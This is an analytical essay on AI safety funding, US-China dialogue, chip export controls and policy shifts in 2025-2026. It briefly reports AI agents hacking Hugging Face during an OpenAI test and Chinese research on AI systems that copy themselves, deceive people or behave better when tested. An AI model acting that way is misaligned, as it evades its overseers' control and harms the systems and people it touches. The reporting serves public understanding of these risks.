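An American foundation must comply with China's Overseas NGO Law to pay for a safety workshop in Beijing. The law bars foreign nonprofits from operating or financing activities in China unless they register an office there or file each temporary project through a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the project's money. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) also cites a 2023 amendment to the Charity Law, under which charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

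Chinese donors haven't filled the gap. They gave about 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but the figures don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety. EconoTimes quoted the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money." Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and found no equivalent of the American safety nonprofits, which often begin with a few unusual people and one rich patron. In the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he reported that the work is done instead at universities, where researchers have academic careers to protect. One professor told him that *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress that many Americans in the field have read, was "too political."

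An American donor who reads reports of foreign influence could easily decide that a grant involving Beijing isn't worth the risk of a subpoena. In June 2026 Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign campaigns against American data centers, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign*. That report concerned Neville Singham, an American businessman based in China, and had nothing to do with the four dialogue organizations. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, similarly traced foreign billionaires' money to the coalition behind a bill to stop data center construction.

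Some of the suspicion has a better basis. The human rights group HRF counted roughly 3,000 papers that two state-backed Chinese laboratories had written with foreign researchers since 2020, some on recognizing people by how they walk. Concordia wrote its risk framework with another state-backed laboratory, so an American who funded Concordia could expect questions about where safety research ends, even though a meeting about loss of control is very different from joint work on surveillance.

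Jaan Tallinn wants an agreement with Beijing, but his Survival and Flourishing Fund excludes charities in countries it considers adversarial to the United States, so it presumably can't fund a Chinese charity to help bring one about.

Chinese commentators are wary of safety talks too. In 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that such talks might be another attempt to contain China's technology (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). A Chinese scientist who attends a foreign-funded dialogue therefore takes a risk as well.

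### Why donors spend so little on dialogue

Few people can do this work, which requires understanding AI, reading Chinese well enough to notice when an official English translation differs from the original, and having the trust of people in both countries. The same names keep appearing. Yao signed the statements from each of the first three dialogues, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Two analysts, Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad, wrote most of the 2026 briefings listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Safe AI Forum does employ a specialist in Chinese AI governance, Emmie Hine, according to the contributor notes to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026).

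The work is also cheap. A three-day meeting of 20 or 30 people costs far less than a think tank with 50 employees. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, the fund, which supports backchannel diplomacy and other work, spread $1.67 million across 10 projects on nuclear, biological and AI risks that year. With grants of that average size, $167,000, a donor could support many dialogues and still hardly appear in a table of large grants.

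Low costs and legal barriers don't fully explain why dialogue organizations receive so little funding. The Overseas NGO Law doesn't apply in Geneva, yet the Simon Institute got only about $730,000 a year from the field's largest donor. Funding could also ease the shortage of qualified people. When Open Philanthropy first funded CSET in 2019, demand for AI policy analysts also exceeded supply, and its money let Georgetown hire and train them. No funder has made a comparable investment in people who could negotiate with China.

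Donors' opinions probably account for some of the difference. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser counted the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment among the field's concrete achievements. He credited such progress to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. A good dialogue would also fit that description, but he didn't list one. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving appealed for new donors, partly so that they could support areas its main donor doesn't.

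Hawkish donors do not fully explain the limited funding for dialogue, because donors who want an agreement with China have mostly tried to persuade Americans to support one. Open Philanthropy is the largest known funder of both the Safe AI Forum and the Simon Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which also favors cooperation, spent more than twice as much on marketing and communications in 2025 as the two groups have received in total from Open Philanthropy's published grants.

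### Chinese safety research in 2026

Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Single months can mislead, but the longer trend is also upward. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the preceding half year and identified 11 key research groups. By 2026 there were 28 such groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one in ten papers.

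Much of this research closely resembles Western work. Labenz found Chinese papers on AI systems that copy themselves, deceive people, or behave better when they detect a test. In July 2026 he attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers named centers in Berkeley and London as their models. He estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, so China may be behind by a modest multiple or hardly behind.

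The companies look much worse. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. It could match published safety results to only 31, and only nine models had results by launch. The total includes older models, and companies may test in private. Still, Labenz acknowledged that Chinese companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish plans for managing severe risks never did so. His best guess was that they see setting standards as the government's job.

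The Chinese government's priorities are mixed. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. For donors, the growth in papers mostly shows that American scientists now have many more informed people to talk to, though those people may not be able to change what DeepSeek or Alibaba releases.

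### A Chinese-led organization and the calls at the United Nations

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, a year after proposing it. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Observers told Euronews that China was deliberately building a separate track for global AI governance.

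The organization may appeal to governments that care more about getting AI than restraining it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reported that at one international meeting that summer, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent only working-level officials. If Washington stays away and Beijing offers training and technology, many countries will have a practical reason to accept Chinese leadership, whatever they think about superintelligence.

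Kynge (2026) argued in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* that China wants to set the rules for how people use AI. Those rules might cover more than safety, since the rights group HRIC (2026) cited research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so a delegate who endorses a Chinese text on AI *anquan* with runaway systems in mind can find that it also covers censorship.

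Calls for restraint were much stronger at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, summarized the week. On Monday the scientific panel, which the Simon Institute had advised on, warned that safeguards were "unravelling." AI agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test. Also on Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for cooperation, shared testing standards and better reporting of incidents.

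It is hard to say how much the Simon Institute contributed to these developments. Its advice helped shape the panel, but a major hacking incident would have made diplomats nervous even if the institute had never briefed them. The 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members, and a declaration without the United States has little influence over the companies that most need to slow down.

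### Whether dialogue gives China time or status

Critics think Beijing uses these conversations to look responsible while it catches up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicted that China wouldn't negotiate about AI safety in good faith. He recommended limiting official talks to a few narrow topics and applying maximum pressure through export controls until Beijing had a reason to bargain.

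Some evidence supports the charge about status. A participant in the Biden administration's talks recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first refused to discuss the subject. It later agreed because the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and because talking carried little risk for Beijing. A government that joins for those reasons gets credit for attending without having to change anything.

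The criticism that dialogue gains China time is weaker, at least against Track II work. American companies don't stop training models because Hinton and Yao sign a statement in Shanghai. China would gain time only if Washington delayed chip restrictions or slowed US development for the sake of the talks, and these scientists can't offer either. The criticism applies much more to official negotiations, such as the intergovernmental dialogue the two presidents agreed to in May 2026.

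Thorbecke answered the demand for good faith well. She thinks each side needs to see what the other fears and what it is doing about it, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse for recklessness, but the talks don't need to produce trust or a grand bargain. In the earlier two-state example, a state facing a 60% risk of catastrophe needed 73% confidence in its rival's restraint. A conversation that raised its confidence from 65% to 75% would therefore change its best choice, even if neither side liked the other any better.

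Statements by professors show what Chinese scientists believe, but they are limited evidence of whether China will race, because the Party decides that. The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, is better evidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that a November 2026 article in the journal warned that AI could develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, considered this the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article didn't call for slowing down.

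Beijing's past conduct is more encouraging than its critics allow. According to Labenz, it stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. The government did this for its own reasons and could reverse it at any time, which is much easier than holding back while an American rival moves ahead. But the pause shows that the government can make its AI companies wait, which an American negotiator would need to know before asking for anything.

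## Chip export controls as a test of the two positions

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to delay Chinese AI companies by restricting their access to advanced chips. People from an institution funded by Open Philanthropy helped design the policy. Donors who want to keep a lead over China have good reason to favor the controls, which may worry those who want an agreement with China, also with good reason. Campaigners for a halt want to end the race, but they share the hawks' need to know where the world's AI chips are.

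### What the 2022 rules did

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two rules. According to Covington (2022), a law firm, they aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips itself. The main rule combined several kinds of restriction, which Berkeley Lab summarized for its own staff:

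- Exporters needed a license to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them.
- The same applied to chips made abroad with American technology. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so a Taiwanese factory couldn't freely make these chips for a Chinese customer either.
- Even ordinary goods needed a license if the exporter knew they were going to a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory.
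- Americans needed a license to help those factories.

At first the rule required a license only for chips that reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800, which calculated quickly but had slower connections, and sold them to China legally. BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, the same month Jason Matheny told RAND's staff that their analyses had informed new export controls.

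At a briefing on October 13, 2022, BIS openly tied the rules to a recent speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022). Sullivan had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was previously enough. This is the competition-first position without qualification, and it is very close to the pursuit of superiority that Richard Danzig had warned about.

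### CSET's contribution

The rules closely resembled CSET's earlier advice. They covered chips and chipmaking equipment, but not general AI software. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the photolithography machines that Saif Khan had singled out, announced their own equipment controls in 2023.

By October 2022, Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had all moved from CSET to the White House, though Matheny had left the White House about four months earlier. Alan Estevez, who later became a CSET adviser, was running BIS.

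This doesn't prove that CSET caused the policy. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced lithography machines, and in 2020 it used the rule on foreign-made chips against Huawei. US officials wanted to hold China back before CSET had any alumni in government. CSET's researchers probably had more influence on details of the policy's design, such as which machines mattered and which allies had to agree.

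### The case for controls as a safety measure

A hawk needs no further argument, since the controls hurt a rival. The case for controls as a safety measure has more steps.

Developers need enormous numbers of chips to train the most capable models. A country with fewer chips therefore reaches each level of ability later, and the leader can spend the extra time on testing, security and research into control. Chips are also much easier to restrict than ideas or data, which anyone can copy.

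Export controls can only delay China. If algorithms keep improving as fast as MIRI's researchers estimated, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips could train a model as good as today's best in about two years, and sooner if its stock of chips is growing.

The Oxford race model shows how a delay might help. When the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is too cautious makes it worthwhile for the team behind to cut corners and overtake. The leader therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If controls widen the lead to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 40%.

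But the same formula also provides the main argument against the controls. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk returns to 60%. If they raise it to 1, the risk is 70%, which is worse than having no controls. Within the model, then, the dispute is about whether controls increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. Supporters mostly discuss the effect on the lead, while critics mostly discuss the effect on enmity.

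### The case against

In October 2022, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment published the essay *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*. "Bet" is a fair word because the United States was giving up sales and some of its leverage over Chinese companies in the hope of slowing China later.

The most obvious way the controls could backfire is by leading China to build its own chip industry sooner. Before the controls, Chinese companies that wanted the best chips bought them from Nvidia, regardless of the Party's views on self-reliance. Afterward, they had a commercial reason to help Huawei improve. CSET had wanted to restrict chipmaking equipment first to avoid this.

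Controls might also make talks harder. A government whose rival openly wants the largest possible lead has reason to suspect that a proposal for AI safety limits is another way to hold it back. When senators moved to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill in July 2026, Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

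A lead also doesn't make anyone careful. Companies can use it to go faster, and a government that has called the lead the goal will find it awkward to give up part of it.

### Smuggling, Chinese models and the size of the lead

Smugglers certainly get some chips past the controls. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, almost 70 times the number DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. They wanted the US government to spend more on enforcement.

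Nvidia has since stopped disputing that smuggling happens. Its co-founder Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the law. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) quoted him blaming a "very complicated" supply chain, in which other companies assemble Nvidia's chips into computers.

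Chinese models have improved despite the controls. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American reasoning models of the time, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Lennart Heim of RAND disagreed that month, arguing that export controls take years to have their full effect, that DeepSeek had been able to buy good chips legally before the rules tightened, and that efficient methods help a company with plenty of chips even more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had partly supported this view in 2024, when he said his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

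By late 2026 at least one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked among the world's ten best, according to Rong's article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credited the chip controls with helping the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI stay ahead, but said Chinese companies were finding workarounds.

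The research group Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by about seven months on average since 2023. That is close to MIRI's guess of about six months. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, because American companies also have more money and had a head start.

Seven months is enough time to test a model thoroughly or fix a batch of software flaws, but very little time to solve alignment if the problem is as hard as MIRI believes. Companies also show little sign of using the time for caution. Jaan Tallinn could name only one serious example of an American company holding back, Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model in 2026. AsiaOne reported that Mythos alarmed Beijing because of what such models could do in cyberattacks, and that Chinese companies then set out to develop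 their own versions, as Danzig would have expected.

The evidence on China's chip industry is mixed. In 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, which surprised many people in Washington. But Beijing had been subsidizing chipmakers since well before 2022, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. This suggests that China would pursue self-reliance with or without the controls. China is still far from self-reliant, though, and the Dutch company ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from there (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*).

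The prediction that controls would shut down talks has been the least accurate. With the controls in force, the two governments agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. China might have offered more if Washington had not restricted chip sales. Still, a donor can't say that controls make diplomacy impossible, because the two have continued side by side for four years.

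### The relaxation of 2025

The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, on terms that varied by country group. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

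The Trump administration changed direction more than once on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. In August it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%.

People at safety-funded institutions opposed the relaxation. In October 2025 Khan, by then at the Institute for Progress, argued against letting China buy a less powerful version of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, because the sales would shrink America's advantage in computing power. He had recommended roughly the same policy at CSET six years earlier, but the government now preferred to sell the chips.

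The 2025 policy let Chinese companies buy more chips, but it is hard to call it a victory for the cooperation-first side. In return, the US government asked for a share of the revenue, when it could have asked for safety tests, inspections or a promise about military use. A donor who values controls mainly as something to bargain with should be disappointed by that exchange.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

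The 2022 rules restricted chip shipments, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in Malaysia. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule to close this gap.

Suppliers now need a license to provide chips for data centers anywhere that give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that the requirement begins at 12 million units of total processing performance, which the chip rules also use and which multiplies speed by bit length. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, worth about $23 million at 2025 prices. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

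The rule also requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts US-based companies that file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. The rule formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Ending those controls is a loss for safety, because anyone who receives stolen or exported weights avoids the entire cost of training.

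A limit of 750 H100s would make training a leading model very slow. Under the favorable assumptions MIRI's researchers used, 750 H100s would need over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they would pass 10²⁴, the level above which MIRI wants to ban training, in about 15 days. Such a limit would therefore do a lot to preserve an American lead but very little to enforce a halt.

According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The bureau's announcement gave national security as the reason and did not mention accidents or loss of control. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race." A safety donor could welcome the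 rule for different reasons, but the people who wrote it probably don't share them.

### The chip bills before Congress

Congress wants to go further and put parts of the policy into law, which would make them harder for a president to relax. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed this one.

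The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened the bill so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips that leave the United States.

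The bills have supporters in both parties, including the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. The main opposition to such measures has come from Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, rather than from people worried about racing. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar provision from the defense bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting the provision.

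### China's proposed controls on AI exports

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing list, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, it would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the Party-run Global Times.

Rong set out the tests for large models. A model's core technology would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three conditions:

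- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the first figure to decide which American models companies had to report. Whether one government borrowed it from the other or each chose it independently, sharing a threshold could help if they ever negotiate a limit.

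The draft mainly restricts selling the technology, licensing it abroad, handing a company over to foreign owners, or installing an unpublished model in another country. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps or websites. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the controls would not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro despite its ranking, but they would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has over two trillion parameters and is not open. This makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable property in China, but less sense as protection against misuse, because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights.

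The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI systems that write and alter malicious software on their own, and American officials fear such systems just as much.

The draft may partly reflect the hardening of the rivalry that critics of US controls predicted. The ministry said it wasn't aimed at any country, but Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, complained of "certain countries" that restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, so there is some resentment of American policy. Rong, however, attributed much of the push to Meta's attempted takeover of Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents. Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itto Meta for more than $2 billion. Beijing prohibited the deal in April 2026. China might well want rules against losing its successful AI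 companies even if it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

### Why a halt also requires chip tracking

People with very different aims have asked for much the same records of AI chips and their locations. MIRI's draft agreement can't work unless governments know where nearly all the AI chips are. Eric Schmidt and his co-authors wanted governments to track advanced chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists. Warren supports the chip bills to keep the chips from China, and told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

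| | Chip Security Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find chips that someone has diverted to China | Enforce a halt everywhere |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips exported from the United States | All groups above 16 H100s, including American ones |
| Who checks | The US Commerce Department | American and Chinese inspectors together |

A donor who wants a treaty might still support the Chip Security Act, because engineers must learn to track chips reliably before any government will rely on the results for its security. Nvidia said in late November 2026 that it would require many of its foreign cloud customers to use software that can track processors for US audits, so engineers may gain some of this experience even without the law.

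However, the act is weaker than a treaty would need. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee approved in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent this kind of evasion. The act would also give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement.

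The two aims conflict more seriously over trust. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed putting location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door." Chinese officials had good reason to ask, since the tracking was meant to be used against them. If they come to see every tracking device as an American spying tool, they will be much less willing to accept one in a treaty.

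Export controls could also make chips harder to count. MIRI's plan works best while nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on a few foreign machines. If controls lead China to make advanced chips without those machines, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter the factories and count them.

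## How funders and grantees changed after the 2025 US turn to AI dominance

The Trump administration that took office in January 2025 wanted to stay ahead of China, as Biden's had, but it had much less patience for AI safety. Safety funders had built much of their influence through officials who left with Biden. Some grantees began to argue for safety in the language of American strength. Others looked for allies among churches, unions and voters, and a few carried on as before.

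### The turn in Washington

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order on AI safety, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which called for AI systems free of "engineered social agendas." According to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. Although the word "dominance" was newer, Biden's officials had also wanted the largest possible lead. But Biden had combined that goal with safety reports from AI companies, which Trump dropped.

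Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris on February 11 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and protecting workers as AI spreads. But *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him as saying he didn't mean that all safety concerns should "go out the window."

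The administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It focused mostly on cutting regulation, building data centers and selling American AI to allies. It also called for research on keeping AI systems under control, government tests of the most capable models, and a study of ways to track chips. Parts of a safety group's agenda could still fit the government's, provided the group presented them as security. The government's testing body had already made that adjustment in June, when the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute four months earlier.

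Describing AI safety work as a security matter didn't protect its funders from political attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited the company. A year later, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that Trump's allies had opened "a new front" against Anthropic and safety advocates with ties to effective altruism.

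Sacks also wanted to loosen the limits on chip sales abroad that CSET alumni had helped design. A donor couldn't win over this administration just by being tough on China, because part of the White House expected America to dominate by selling its chips to the world, while the safety-funded hawks wanted to keep the best chips out of China.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 essay

Shortly before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its chief executive and its president, Berger and Oehlsen, published *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, in which they called it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI." Open Philanthropy (2025) featured the essay in its newsletter on November 6.

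In 2019 Open Philanthropy complained that security officials were too focused on technological superiority, and argued that pursuing it single-mindedly could itself cause accidents and arms races. Berger and Oehlsen's later support for keeping democracies ahead is compatible with that complaint, but the emphasis is very different. Although they still worried that fast-changing military systems might lead to "inadvertent escalation," they didn't warn that trying to stay ahead could make this more likely. The only race they criticized was the one between companies.

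Open Philanthropy also gave no argument for the new position, which appears in one sentence at the end of a paragraph about geopolitics. None of its three categories of grants (visibility into what AI can do, safeguards, and people and institutions) is about keeping a lead. The sentence probably describes what Open Philanthropy wanted for the world rather than what it planned to fund.

The change on regulation was larger. Berger and Oehlsen quoted Luke Muehlhauser's 2020 doubts about whether tighter rules would help or harm, to show how uncertain the early years had been. By 2025 they thought there were many policy levers that governments "can and should use right now." They were still skeptical of rules aimed at smaller harms, but uncertainty about whether regulation would do more good than harm no longer kept them from endorsing particular bills.

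One of those bills was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a safety bill that senators from both parties introduced in December 2024, before Trump took office. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check whether the most powerful models could help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Berger and Oehlsen listed it next to California's SB 53 as a proposal to make large developers adopt safety practices. Their approval shows that they would support safety rules under a nationalist title, but not that Open Philanthropy had come to share the administration's view.

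Funders still saw loss of control and catastrophic misuse as the main risks, and they still valued research on international institutions and coordination between countries. They wanted to keep funding people who disagreed with them and with each other. They also insisted that safety work remain bipartisan, though this had become harder.

It is hard to tell how much the new administration influenced any of this. Berger and Oehlsen traced AI's geopolitical importance to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and CSET's chip research was funded even earlier. The sentence about democracies came later, when Republicans were in power in Washington and the organization was looking for new donors.

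The grant program's name also changed. Open Philanthropy listed its 2023 grants to RAND under "potential risks from advanced AI," but by the November 2025 newsletter the program was called "Navigating Transformative AI," which doesn't mention risks. Under the new name, the program still funded familiar work, such as FAR.AI's technical safety research and a Berkeley project to measure how well AI can carry out cyberattacks.

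### Three grantees before and after

CSET's public events moved toward the administration's vocabulary, most obviously in its 2025 symposium on how the United States wins the technology competition. But CSET was already using similar language in 2019, when it published a paper on chips with "Competitive Advantage of the United States" in the title. Its 2025 appointments don't suggest an effort to please the White House, since Toner came from Open Philanthropy and Estevez had run Biden's export controls.

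The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy has also funded, changed more clearly. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that named no country and said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote and which came out in March 2025, discusses the same danger in terms of deterrence, sabotage and American chip factories. The paper appeared less than two months after Trump's order, so work on it probably began before the order.

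The center didn't use that language everywhere. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told the center's newsletter readers that the elections had gone well for supporters of regulation. They also described a dispute among safety advocates over whether to persuade developers to stop or to help the most responsible developers stay ahead. This dispute resembles the disagreement about China, but it concerns companies rather than countries.

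MIRI hardly changed its position. In November 2025, ten months after dominance became US policy, it published a draft agreement for a halt, proposing much the same thing as in its 2023 draft treaty. MIRI could hold its position more easily than CSET because its donors already agreed with it and it had no officials as regular clients.

Redwood Research, a technical group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has kept to its existing work, which doesn't depend much on who wins the AI race. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyze what had happened.

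### The Future of Life Institute's American coalition

FLI looked for power outside the national-security establishment, among groups such as the unions and Christian organizations that endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. After the November 2026 elections, its head of US policy claimed victory in "ruby red and navy blue states" (Kleinman, 2026, *The pro-human movement is winning*). He complained about AI companions for children, the replacement of workers, and data centers that communities didn't want, but didn't mention extinction or China.

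In 2021 FLI openly aimed to discourage nationalism, but in its new messaging it neither accepts the race with China nor argues against it. A parent in Utah can join the movement without having an opinion about China. This makes the coalition larger, but Congress can learn very little from it about whether these voters would support a treaty.

FLI continued its international work while building this coalition. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. That month it also responded to a joint statement by heads of state by demanding limits on AI that improves itself. Its diplomatic staff kept working on the China question, which its domestic campaign did not address.

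### Safety money in the 2026 midterms

American charities and private foundations cannot legally support candidates. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a campaign, and in 2026 several of these committees fought over AI regulation. Those on the safety side got most of their money from Anthropic, people who work in AI, and unions. Curi described Coefficient Giving as a longtime funder of safety groups but didn't list it among the donors to candidates.

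| Network | Main known money | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
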